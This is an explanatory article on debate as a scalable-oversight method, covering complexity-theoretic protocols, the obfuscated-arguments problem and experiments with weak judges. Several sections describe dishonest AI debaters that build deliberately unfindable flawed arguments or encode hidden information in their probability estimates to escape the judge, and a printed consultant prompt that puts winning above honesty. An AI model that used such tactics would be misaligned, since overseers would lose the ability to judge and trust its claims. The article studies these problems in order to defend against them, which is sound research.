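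The task is written as a program with *T* steps, which may be instructions in ordinary language. Some steps may call for human judgement, such as whether two clauses of a contract conflict. Only the judge consults real people, so a debater that reaches such a step predicts what people would say, using what it learned in training.

Human judgement is also why the protocol needs two debaters. In classical interactive proofs, a single prover is enough for every PSPACE question, but that theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. Two competing debaters make efficient checking possible again. In 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a single prover is enough if we also assume either that the computation's result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong, or that those answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

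The 2023 paper has three main protocols. In the table, *S* is the amount of memory the program uses, *l* is the length of one question to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. O(*T* log *T*) means at most some constant times *T* log *T*, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with *T*.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
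|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed human answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, fixed human answers | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, varying human answers | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

The honest debater always wins when human answers are fixed, and wins at least three times in five when they vary. Repeating the debate can raise that rate.

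### A dispute in a million steps

Suppose the program has a million steps and everyone would answer each question of judgement in the same way. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" and writes down what happened at every step. Bob also runs the program and gets "no". He goes through Alice's record and finds that at step 618,034 she added 317 and 586 and wrote 913 instead of 903. Every later step may follow correctly from the numbers before it, so this could be the only mistake.

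Bob names the step. The judge looks up the two numbers, adds them, gets 903 and rules for Bob without reading anything else. If the disputed step calls for human judgement, the judge asks a person that one question. If all million steps were judgements that took a minute each, one person would need more than eight working years to check the whole record.

Under the halving protocol, Alice does not write a full record. For a program of a million steps, the debaters need 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge inspects about 20 snapshots of the program's memory. This works well if the memory is small. If one snapshot fills ten thousand pages, the judge has to inspect about two hundred thousand pages, and cross-examination is the better choice.

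Unlimited computing power does not help the liar here. A record that begins with the right input and ends with the wrong output must contain a wrong step, such as 317 + 586 = 913, and more computation cannot make that step correct. An honest Bob can find it by running the program once. If Alice is right, Bob has no wrong step to name, so he loses.

The judge's share of the work can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits a judge must read. For a logic circuit with a million gates, 23 are enough. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate Bob disputes, and three for that gate's output and two inputs. They also proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the count grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

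The 2026 paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is slightly optimistic. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input, while the upper bound also depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. A checking circuit with a trillion gates would raise the upper bound to 43 queries, which is still very little to read. A bigger limitation is that the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

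### When people give different answers

Real raters disagree, so the third protocol treats each human answer as random. The 2023 paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and people will disagree about whether some studies have them.

Alice first states the probability that a rater would call a particular study flawed, say 0.75. The debaters then draw the outcome together, so that Alice cannot choose it. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and the review continues without it. As long as one debater picks at random, the other cannot influence the result.

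Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing the probability Alice stated. The judge then puts the question to many raters and rules for Alice if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 0.75.

How close it must be depends on how much small errors affect the final output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a program *K*-Lipschitz if shifting the probabilities of human answers by at most some small amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than *K* times that amount. Suppose a program outputs "yes" only if a million separate judgements are all "yes". If every judgement is certain to be "yes", the program always outputs "yes", but if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being "no", it does so only about 37 per cent of the time. *K* is then above 600,000, and Alice could ruin the result with errors too small for any practical survey to detect.

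A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose the program puts one question to a million raters and two thirds of them lean towards "yes". About a sixth of all the raters would have to switch to "no" before the result flips, so *K* is about 6.

The protocol sets its tolerance according to *K*, so that all the errors Alice can make without being caught together shift the final probability by less than 1/150. This makes the number of human answers grow with *K*². Once *K* reaches the square root of *T*, which is a thousand for a million-step program, the theorem no longer guarantees any saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are most interested in the case where *K* stays constant as *T* grows, because the number of human answers then stays constant too.

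The number of answers the judge needs is constant but large. When Bob disputes a step, the judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. That is about 20 million answers for a single step when *K* = 1, and more than 700 million when *K* = 6. Running the whole million-step program with real raters would take a million answers at most. The margins in the proof are generous, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce these figures a lot. The theorem describes how the number of answers depends on the length of the task, but its constants are useless for estimating how many answers an experiment would need.

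The researchers also proved the stochastic theorem in Lean 4, a system in which a computer checks each line of a proof, so there is good reason to trust the mathematics. The proof, in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness and the number of queries each party makes, but not memory use or any running time other than queries. Its constants differ from those printed in the 2023 paper, where the researchers advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

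Randomness in the model accounts for disagreement among raters but not for mistakes they share. If most raters overlook the same flaw in a study, their answer still counts as correct under the theorem. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes human judges' biases as highly correlated, both over time and between judges, which would make shared mistakes likely.

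Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters also have some freedom in what else they tell the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that Alice can shift her stated probabilities slightly, stay within the tolerance and still win. The pattern of shifts can convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. They propose that the debaters check for persistent bias across a window of steps. This reduces how much Alice can convey, but they do not claim that it stops her completely.

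### The argument must be written out in full

In the debates described so far, someone else gives the debaters the program. The 2023 theorems also cover a model that proposes its own solution and argues for it. In that case, the program is the procedure for checking the argument, such as going through a research plan and confirming that each step is justified. If people could verify the whole argument given enough time, the judge has to check only a small part of it, and essentially the same bounds apply.

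*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, describes the class of problems that meet this condition as more limited than the one in the 2018 theorem. That theorem covered arguments of exponential length, because perfect debaters could search them. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has to carry out every step, so the task must be feasible. The newer protocol therefore does not help the honest debater in the prime-counting game.

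An AI system may also find a correct answer quickly but be unable to set out how it did so in steps people could check, as in the medical-scan example. Alice would then have no record to submit for Bob to search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised this limit themselves in 2023 and asked whether some intermediate model could handle such computations while still giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

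Even when people could check every step, writing them all down may be a lot of work. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large software change works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In their example of the disputed library call, the debaters spelled out only the part of the argument they disagreed on. Doubly-efficient debate instead requires every step to be written down, to protect the honest debater, who can then always find a false step by doing the task. The honest debater loses that protection if Alice may break her claim into smaller claims that neither debater knows how to check.

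## Can an honest debater answer an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

In OpenAI's debate experiments with people, dishonest debaters eventually found a tactic that cross-examination could not defeat. They built arguments with many steps, at least one of them fatally wrong, but neither they nor their honest opponents could find the error, so questioning could not reveal it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020 and reported that they had no fix for it.

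The tactic threatens recursive debate, in which Alice supports a claim by splitting it into smaller ones and Bob picks the smaller claim he thinks is false. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. The 2018 theorem assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always picks correctly. A real debater in Bob's role may be certain that the whole claim is false without knowing which smaller claim to attack.

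### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose *N* is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that *N* is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice still claims that *N* is prime. She divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into 100 intervals, each about equally likely to contain it, and claims for each one that it contains no factor.

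Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Bob knows that one must be false but can't reliably tell which, because if he could, he could repeat the trick on smaller and smaller intervals and factor *N*. So he picks one at random and finds the lie 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, Alice defends a true claim and wins. If the debate goes through three rounds of splitting, with 100 parts in each, Bob has to find the lie three times, and his chance falls to one in a million.

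Barnes and Christiano give a similar example but doubt that it would fool a judge in practice. An honest Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so his failure to find the flaw means little. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones.

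Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim F, Alice chooses a statement A that neither debater can decide. She then asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. By choosing further statements suitably, she can split each assertion in the same way, and after seven rounds she has 128 claims, one of which is false. In a physics debate, she would choose sub-claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if her main answer is wrong.

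The judge cannot simply penalise Bob for failing to find a flaw in Alice's argument. When Alice is lying, an honest Bob says that there must be an error somewhere, though he cannot point to it. When Alice is right, a dishonest Bob can say the same. Any step the judge checks will be correct if Alice is right and almost certainly correct if she is lying. Siding with Alice rewards obfuscation, but siding with Bob makes it impossible to win with any long argument. An expert might sense that Alice's argument is oddly constructed, but that sense often comes from solving many similar problems, and a layperson cannot check it.

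Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless many steps fail. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA. MA contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs short enough to write out in full and check efficiently with the help of coin tosses. Doubly-efficient debate accepts this restriction and makes Alice write everything out. DeepMind's next protocol relies on robustness instead.

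### Bob gives odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In July 2026 they released a corrected version, after three new co-authors had found and fixed an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to say which part of an argument is false. He gives each part a probability, and it is Alice who must say where his estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

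1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is. A random draw then produces "yes" with Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer, so she earns more on average if Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She splits the claim into sub-claims, and an agreed rule determines whether the claim is true once the answers to the sub-claims are known.
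3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. It may depend on how the draws for earlier sub-claims came out.
4. A random draw marks each sub-claim true or false with Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns these marks into a verdict on the claim. This verdict decides Alice's reward for the round.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
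6. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

The reward in each round works like a bet. Suppose Bob gave the current claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.3 if it is "false". If Bob's estimates for the sub-claims also make the claim true 30 per cent of the time, Alice gains nothing on average. She profits on average only if Bob's estimates contradict each other or the judge, and she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Bob loses whatever she gains. The stakes rise from round to round, so the final comparison with human judgement counts most.

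### The hundred intervals again

Alice again claims that *N* is prime. Bob runs the quick test and gives her claim a probability of 0, so she earns nothing from the first draw. She splits the claim into the same 100 intervals.

Bob now has to avoid contradicting himself. If he gave each interval an independent 99 per cent chance of containing no factor, all 100 claims would come out true about 37 per cent of the time, and Alice could say that his 0 was too low and be rewarded for it. But he can let each probability depend on how the earlier claims came out. He gives the first claim a one-in-100 chance of being false. If it comes out true, he gives the second a one-in-99 chance, and so on. Once one comes out false, he treats the rest as true. Exactly one of the 100 claims is then false every time, which is consistent with his 0.

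Alice must choose an interval to continue with, and before any draws Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.99. Suppose the debate ends here and the judge can settle the claim she picks. If she says 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, for an average of zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are swapped and the average is still zero. Splitting the interval further does not help her, because Bob can spread his 1 per cent of doubt over the next 100 intervals. Alice won 99 times out of 100 with this lie under the old rules, but now she gains nothing on average, because she does not know where the factor is either.

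Bob's odds are wrong, since the factor lies in one particular interval. They succeed because Alice knows no more than Bob about which interval it is, and his odds are computationally indistinguishable from the truth for her. No test within her computing power can separate outcomes drawn from his odds from the true answers by more than a small margin on average. Someone who had factored *N* could tell them apart by checking whether the one false claim was always in the right place.

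The proof has to show that suitable odds exist for every strategy Alice might use, including ones less tidy than the interval trick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice could run a test that distinguishes his draws from the truth, they shift his odds to reduce the difference, then look for another test. They prove the process stops after a limited number of corrections. Each correction uses only computations Alice can do, so the final Bob can be built from a limited number of calls to her abilities.

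The researchers point out that nobody could carry out these corrections, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists and limits how large he has to be, but training would have to find him without them. The proof also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice can compute. That is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but a stronger Alice might have abilities that Bob lacks, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

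### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem uses a number ρ (rho), which measures how much small errors about the sub-claims can affect the main claim. The debaters split a claim *d* times before the judge steps in. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last round.

- Completeness: suppose Alice can split the question so that no split has a sensitivity above ρ, and can answer every sub-claim correctly. Then an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
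- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η (eta). The smaller the margin, the more computing power Bob needs.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average, while an Alice who always lies earns at most η. Bob must therefore keep η well below 1/256 for the difference to be useful, and the computation he needs grows with 1/η².

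Soundness here is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate because it holds only on average over a collection of questions, so a lie may still succeed on some of them. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and a strategy that counters one dishonest Alice may fail against another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. They prove that if Alice leads and the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. To approximate this in training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

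They add that developers could tell whether training had succeeded from Alice's average reward, because without suitable arguments it would stay below a known threshold. But a high reward is reassuring only if Bob is close to his best reply, because Alice can also get a high reward against a badly trained Bob. The developers would need some other way to rule out bad training.

### Stable and unstable arguments

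An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its sub-claims can change the answer to the main claim only slightly. More exactly, suppose Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if his estimates give the wrong verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ times ε.

Li and colleagues give an example of a stable argument. Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and both sides accept that it is if most of the published papers support it. If 66 of 99 papers do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If Bob lowers the probability that each paper is right by one percentage point, he can make the verdict wrong in at most about 4 per cent of draws, even if he arranges for the papers to be wrong together. So ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

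The claim that none of the 100 intervals contains a factor is unstable, because a single false sub-claim overturns it. If *N* is prime, all 100 sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can still use the same odds as before, with exactly one false claim in every draw, which makes the verdict wrong every time. He is off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, so ρ is 100.

This matters because an honest Alice can defend herself only by pointing to one of Bob's errors. In a debate with one split and stakes set for ρ = 4, she would earn 1/16, or 0.0625, from the first draw against an honest Bob, but a dishonest Bob denies her that reward by giving her true claim a probability of 0. To stay consistent in the debate about papers, he then has to put at least 26 per cent doubt on some supporting paper. Alice picks that paper, says his estimate is too low and gains at least 0.26 when the judge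 confirms it. In the debate about intervals, the largest error she can find is one percentage point, so she gains only 0.01.

The error in the 2025 theorem came from the definition of stability. The original definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, the ones he states after seeing the earlier draws. But if the first 99 intervals have come out without a factor, the dishonest Bob gives the last claim a probability of 0, which is the largest possible error. The original definition therefore did not cover him, even though his overall error on each claim was tiny. The corrected definition limits the overall errors instead.

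Only the completeness guarantee requires stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, a liar still gains nothing, but an honest Alice may not earn her reward either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, and acknowledge that the protocol cannot separate true arguments from false ones when they are unstable. This is the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, so prover-estimator debate solves it only for stable arguments.

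### How many honest arguments are stable?

Many ordinary arguments resemble the hundred intervals. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails. Similarly, the claim that a contract of several thousand pages contains no costly mistake is false if any clause contains one. DeepMind uses this example to motivate amplified oversight, but the most natural argument for the claim is unstable. The theorem requires only one stable argument for each true answer, and Alice can look for it, but nobody knows how often one exists.

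The early experiments are not encouraging. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, and each reached about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. Honest and dishonest debaters differed by at most four percentage points on the final steps, for example 100 per cent against 96. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. But the debaters had no reason to look for stable arguments, and might have found some if the rules had rewarded it.

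For a large software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough tests to make the conclusion likely even if Bob has doubts about each test. This works well for faults that would show up in many tests. But a fault that appears on only one unusual input could pass almost all of them. The claim that no such input exists is again one in which every part must hold.

The researchers also propose backing each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The judge would then have to know that the pieces are independent, and they caution that more human judgements about the evidence cannot establish this. How to establish it in general remains an open question.

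To make an argument stable, such votes must also bear on the conclusion as a whole. Suppose that an argument has 100 necessary steps and that each rests on a vote among nine pieces of evidence. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is false, with a 1 per cent chance for each step, and that five of the nine pieces of evidence for that step fail together. This lowers his probability for each piece by only about half a percentage point, but on his account the conclusion is always false.

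Completeness also requires Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. An expert's concepts may rest on long experience, and explaining them in simpler terms can make the argument so long that the expert could not find an error in it. Alice then has the right answer but can't earn her reward by arguing for it.

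### Bob's costs

Bob may also need a very large amount of computing power. In the general case, he must represent a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims, and *q* sub-claims have 2 to the power *q* combinations. The proof's bound on his size grows at least as fast as the square of that number. Before counting the bound's other factors, the square is about 262,000 for nine sub-claims and about 10⁶⁰ for 100, which is far beyond any computer.

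Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the number of sub-claims fixed and small however long the question is. This still allows stable arguments, such as a vote among nine papers of which six agree, which has a ρ of 3. The bound covers every strategy Alice could use, and Bob will often need much less. In the debate about *N*, for example, his odds follow a one-sentence rule. But neither the proof nor the interval example shows how much he would need for a typical argument.

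Two problems from doubly-efficient debate also remain open. Judges may share a systematic error, and debaters may hide information, in this case through their choice of sub-claims.

### Catching lies by sampling

In 2026, Li and colleagues removed several of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. They noticed that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists had studied in another context.

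A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers were reversed. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks if the blocks containing any particular sub-claim weigh no more than 1 together. For the hundred intervals, each claim is a block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total is 100. In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, every block includes at least 17 supporting papers. Each unit of weight therefore uses at least 17 of the 66 units available, and the largest total is again 66/17. The weights describe how Bob can lie by spreading his doubts so that the conclusion is wrong as often as possible while no single estimate is far off.

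Every weighting problem of this kind has a paired problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns weights to the sub-claims, which set how often Bob checks each one. If he follows these weights and Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with the papers, Bob chooses at random among the 66 that Alice says support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent.

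In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim and commits to an answer for each sub-claim. Bob computes the sensitivity of the split, and Alice loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he draws a sub-claim according to the plan and the debate continues with it. When the splitting ends, the judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right. If she was wrong at the start, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If she is right and her argument is stable, she always wins, so losing even once in repeated debates exposes her. The table compares three arguments, each with three levels of splitting:

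| What Alice must show at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 in favour | 3.9 | 1.7 per cent | 268 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 100 sub-claims | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

Checking any of these arguments in full would mean checking about a million final claims. Sampling saves a lot of work in the first row and little in the second, but in the third it takes more work than checking everything. Bob's chance in the third row is one in a million, the same as against the obfuscated argument. With the limit set at 4, Alice would lose immediately if she relied on the arguments in the last two rows, even if her answer was correct.

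The guarantee now holds for each question separately. Honesty is also now a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a strategy fitted to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box could do much better on the same argument. This holds even if the checker sees the entire tree of claims, has an honest Bob to help, and chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. If every level has the form in the first row of the table and all the final claims are different, the checker still needs at least 58 answers to be right 99 per cent of the time, including the answers that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human's share to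 a single question, but only by having the debaters work through the whole tree.

A flaw can be anywhere in the argument, so for any plan of checks, some set of false answers would overturn the conclusion and probably be missed. Chen and colleagues report a similar obstacle for protocols with a single AI, where the verifier has to check every human answer if the result depends on all of them being correct.

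The honest Bob in the sampling protocol has little in common with the skilled critic Irving and colleagues imagined in 2018. He understands the argument's structure but uses no knowledge of the subject to decide which claim looks wrong. For a majority vote, a few lines of code could play his part. Li and colleagues ask whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or take advantage of her limited computing power. They also suggest relaxing the black-box assumption, although they find it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a computer program. The lower bound assumes that Bob learns about the answers only through queries, so it does not apply to a Bob who can recognise a weak step from experience, as a good code reviewer often does.

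## Can a weak model judge a debate between strong ones?

The debate theorems assume that the judge can settle a dispute once the debaters have narrowed it far enough. Experiments have to test whether a real judge can follow two stronger debaters that far. DeepMind's first large study of this question dates from July 2024, when Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Those models are now several generations old. The researchers prompted them to debate and judge but did not train them for either role, so the results show how judges cope with untrained debaters.

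### The 2024 experiment

In the main experiment, Gemini Pro 1.5 played every debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For each question the judge chose between two answers, one of them right, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers drew 128 questions from each of nine test sets, which fall into three families:

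- Hidden text: the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, a design known as information asymmetry. The texts were stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very hard science questions.
- No hidden text: judge and debaters see the same question. The five sets covered school and college exam subjects, maths word problems with solutions in code, artificial logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanations.
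- Images: college-level questions that include a picture, which everyone can see. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge these.

Each debate ran for three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing the other's statement for that round. Gemini drafted four versions of each statement and picked the one it rated most persuasive. If there was a hidden text, the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if the exact words appeared in the text. In consultancy, the judge asked questions between rounds. The judges also answered every question alone, and they answered the hidden-text questions once without the text and once with all of it.

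Kenton and colleagues present the judges' accuracy in charts and discuss the differences by way of p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally good, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant. The table compares judging a debate with answering alone, without the text:

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text |
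|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | debate better | debate worse |

On the image questions, debate and answering alone did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11).

The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. The researchers therefore treat GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none on tasks without hidden text. The one significant gain may be due to chance, because even if debate made no difference, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time.

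The benefit of debate is much clearer when the judge can't read the text, but every judge, even a weak model, did better when it could read the text itself than when it relied on quotes from two strong models.

Debate also beat consultancy, with and without hidden text. The main text says consultancy did significantly worse on the image questions, but an appendix lists them as the one test set where it did not. Consultancy was already a weak baseline, and the instructions to the models may have weakened it further. The printed prompt for consultants reminds them that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The printed prompts for debaters tell them to persuade the judge but don't include that reminder, so some of the difference could come from consultants being more dishonest.

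### When the AI chooses its side

A model in training would normally argue for its own answer, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open versions of both protocols. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given itself. In open debate, one debater does the same and the other must argue against that answer. The researchers reused their existing transcripts, keeping those in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer. The model's answer was right on 88 per cent of the hidden-text questions, 84 per cent of those without hidden text and 71 per cent of those with images.

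Judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to side with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they sided with it less often, so they were somewhat less accurate when it was right but much better at noticing when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy hides this difference. In an example with invented acceptance rates, an AI answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of a consultant's answers, right or wrong. The judge is then correct on about 77 questions. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, and is correct on about 75 questions. But if the verdicts served as rewards, consultancy would reward right and wrong answers at the same rate, so training would not favour the right ones. Debate would reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

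This is the study's most encouraging result for a developer who wants a training signal. Its one weakness is that the opponent had to disagree even when the chosen answer was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, so that they may agree.

### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

If debate is to work on future systems, verdicts should improve as the debaters do. The researchers tested this with one-round debates among five debaters, the four models plus Gemini Pro 1.5 with its best-of-four drafting. They ranked the debaters by skill, calculated from wins and losses using Elo, the chess rating system. On the scale they used, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 61 per cent of the time.

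All five debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer. When there was a hidden text, higher-rated debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. Without one, the debaters differed less in rating and the judge's accuracy changed little. The advantage of arguing for the truth also did not clearly grow with skill. This is disappointing because the judge gains nothing from better debaters if they improve equally at defending both sides.

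Even the advantage of arguing for the truth may come partly from how the models were trained, rather than from debate itself. All the debaters had been trained with rewards for honesty, among other qualities, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers. Kenton and colleagues would like to repeat the study with models trained only to be helpful.

### Why hidden text gave better results

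Earlier results had been more favourable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues mainly used one reading test, QuALITY, and hid the story from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone, and the advantage of arguing for the truth was larger when the debaters were more skilled. Experiments with people had produced similar results. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about texts the judges had not read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

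Kenton and colleagues also used QuALITY and, like Khan and colleagues, found that debate was better than having the judge answer alone. Khan and colleagues had also tried a few test sets without hidden text, but only with a judge as strong as the debaters, and debate did no better than direct questioning on those sets.

A judge who has not seen a story can do little better than guess, so any genuine quotation from it helps. The arguing may add very little. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the work by Khan's team, extra rounds of debate did not improve accuracy, and judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Kenton's own judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one. If debaters never need to answer each other, the experiment hardly tests the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

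Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in capability. Hiding a story from the judge removes facts but doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. A judge facing a superhuman system might have all the facts and still be unable to follow the argument.

That objection is right about superhuman reasoning, but the hidden-text experiments are still useful tests of a different obstacle, lack of time. In the example of the long legal contract, an AI that quotes the relevant clauses is doing what the debaters did in these experiments, and the lawyer can easily check the quotations. The main reservation is that the QuALITY stories were short enough for the judges to read in full, and they would have done better if they had, whereas the developers don't have time for a full reading of the contract.

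### What a weak model can stand in for

Using a weaker model as judge comes closer to the gap in ability, but the model has its own weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had got wrong even though no text was hidden from it. Twelve were about logic puzzles, where the task is to work out what follows from a few simple rules. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, often after the honest debater, which was also Gemini Pro 1.5, had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

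This may be partly because the debaters reasoned privately before each statement, while the judge had to answer at once. But when the researchers asked judges to reason first, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that weak judges then trusted their own poor reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to weigh two opposing cases, and propose training judges for the task.

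The other twelve debates concerned common misconceptions, and they failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer, much as debaters did with the iceberg in OpenAI's experiments with people. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the judge overlooked part of the question. One failure came from a logical slip, and one question required outside information to settle.

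A weak model may make debate look less useful than it would be to people, because an attentive person would rarely get the logic puzzles wrong after someone had pointed out the error. It could also make debate look more useful than it would be to people. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than expected from its general ability, and the researchers speculate that models prefer text from their own family. If so, a judge related to the debaters may find them easier to follow, or more convincing, than a person would.

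### When the critic knows more than the judge

By 2026, researchers could run such experiments with far better judges. In May, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. The weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, but the proposer still defends its own answer, so this baseline is harder to beat than the one in the DeepMind study.

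Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41.

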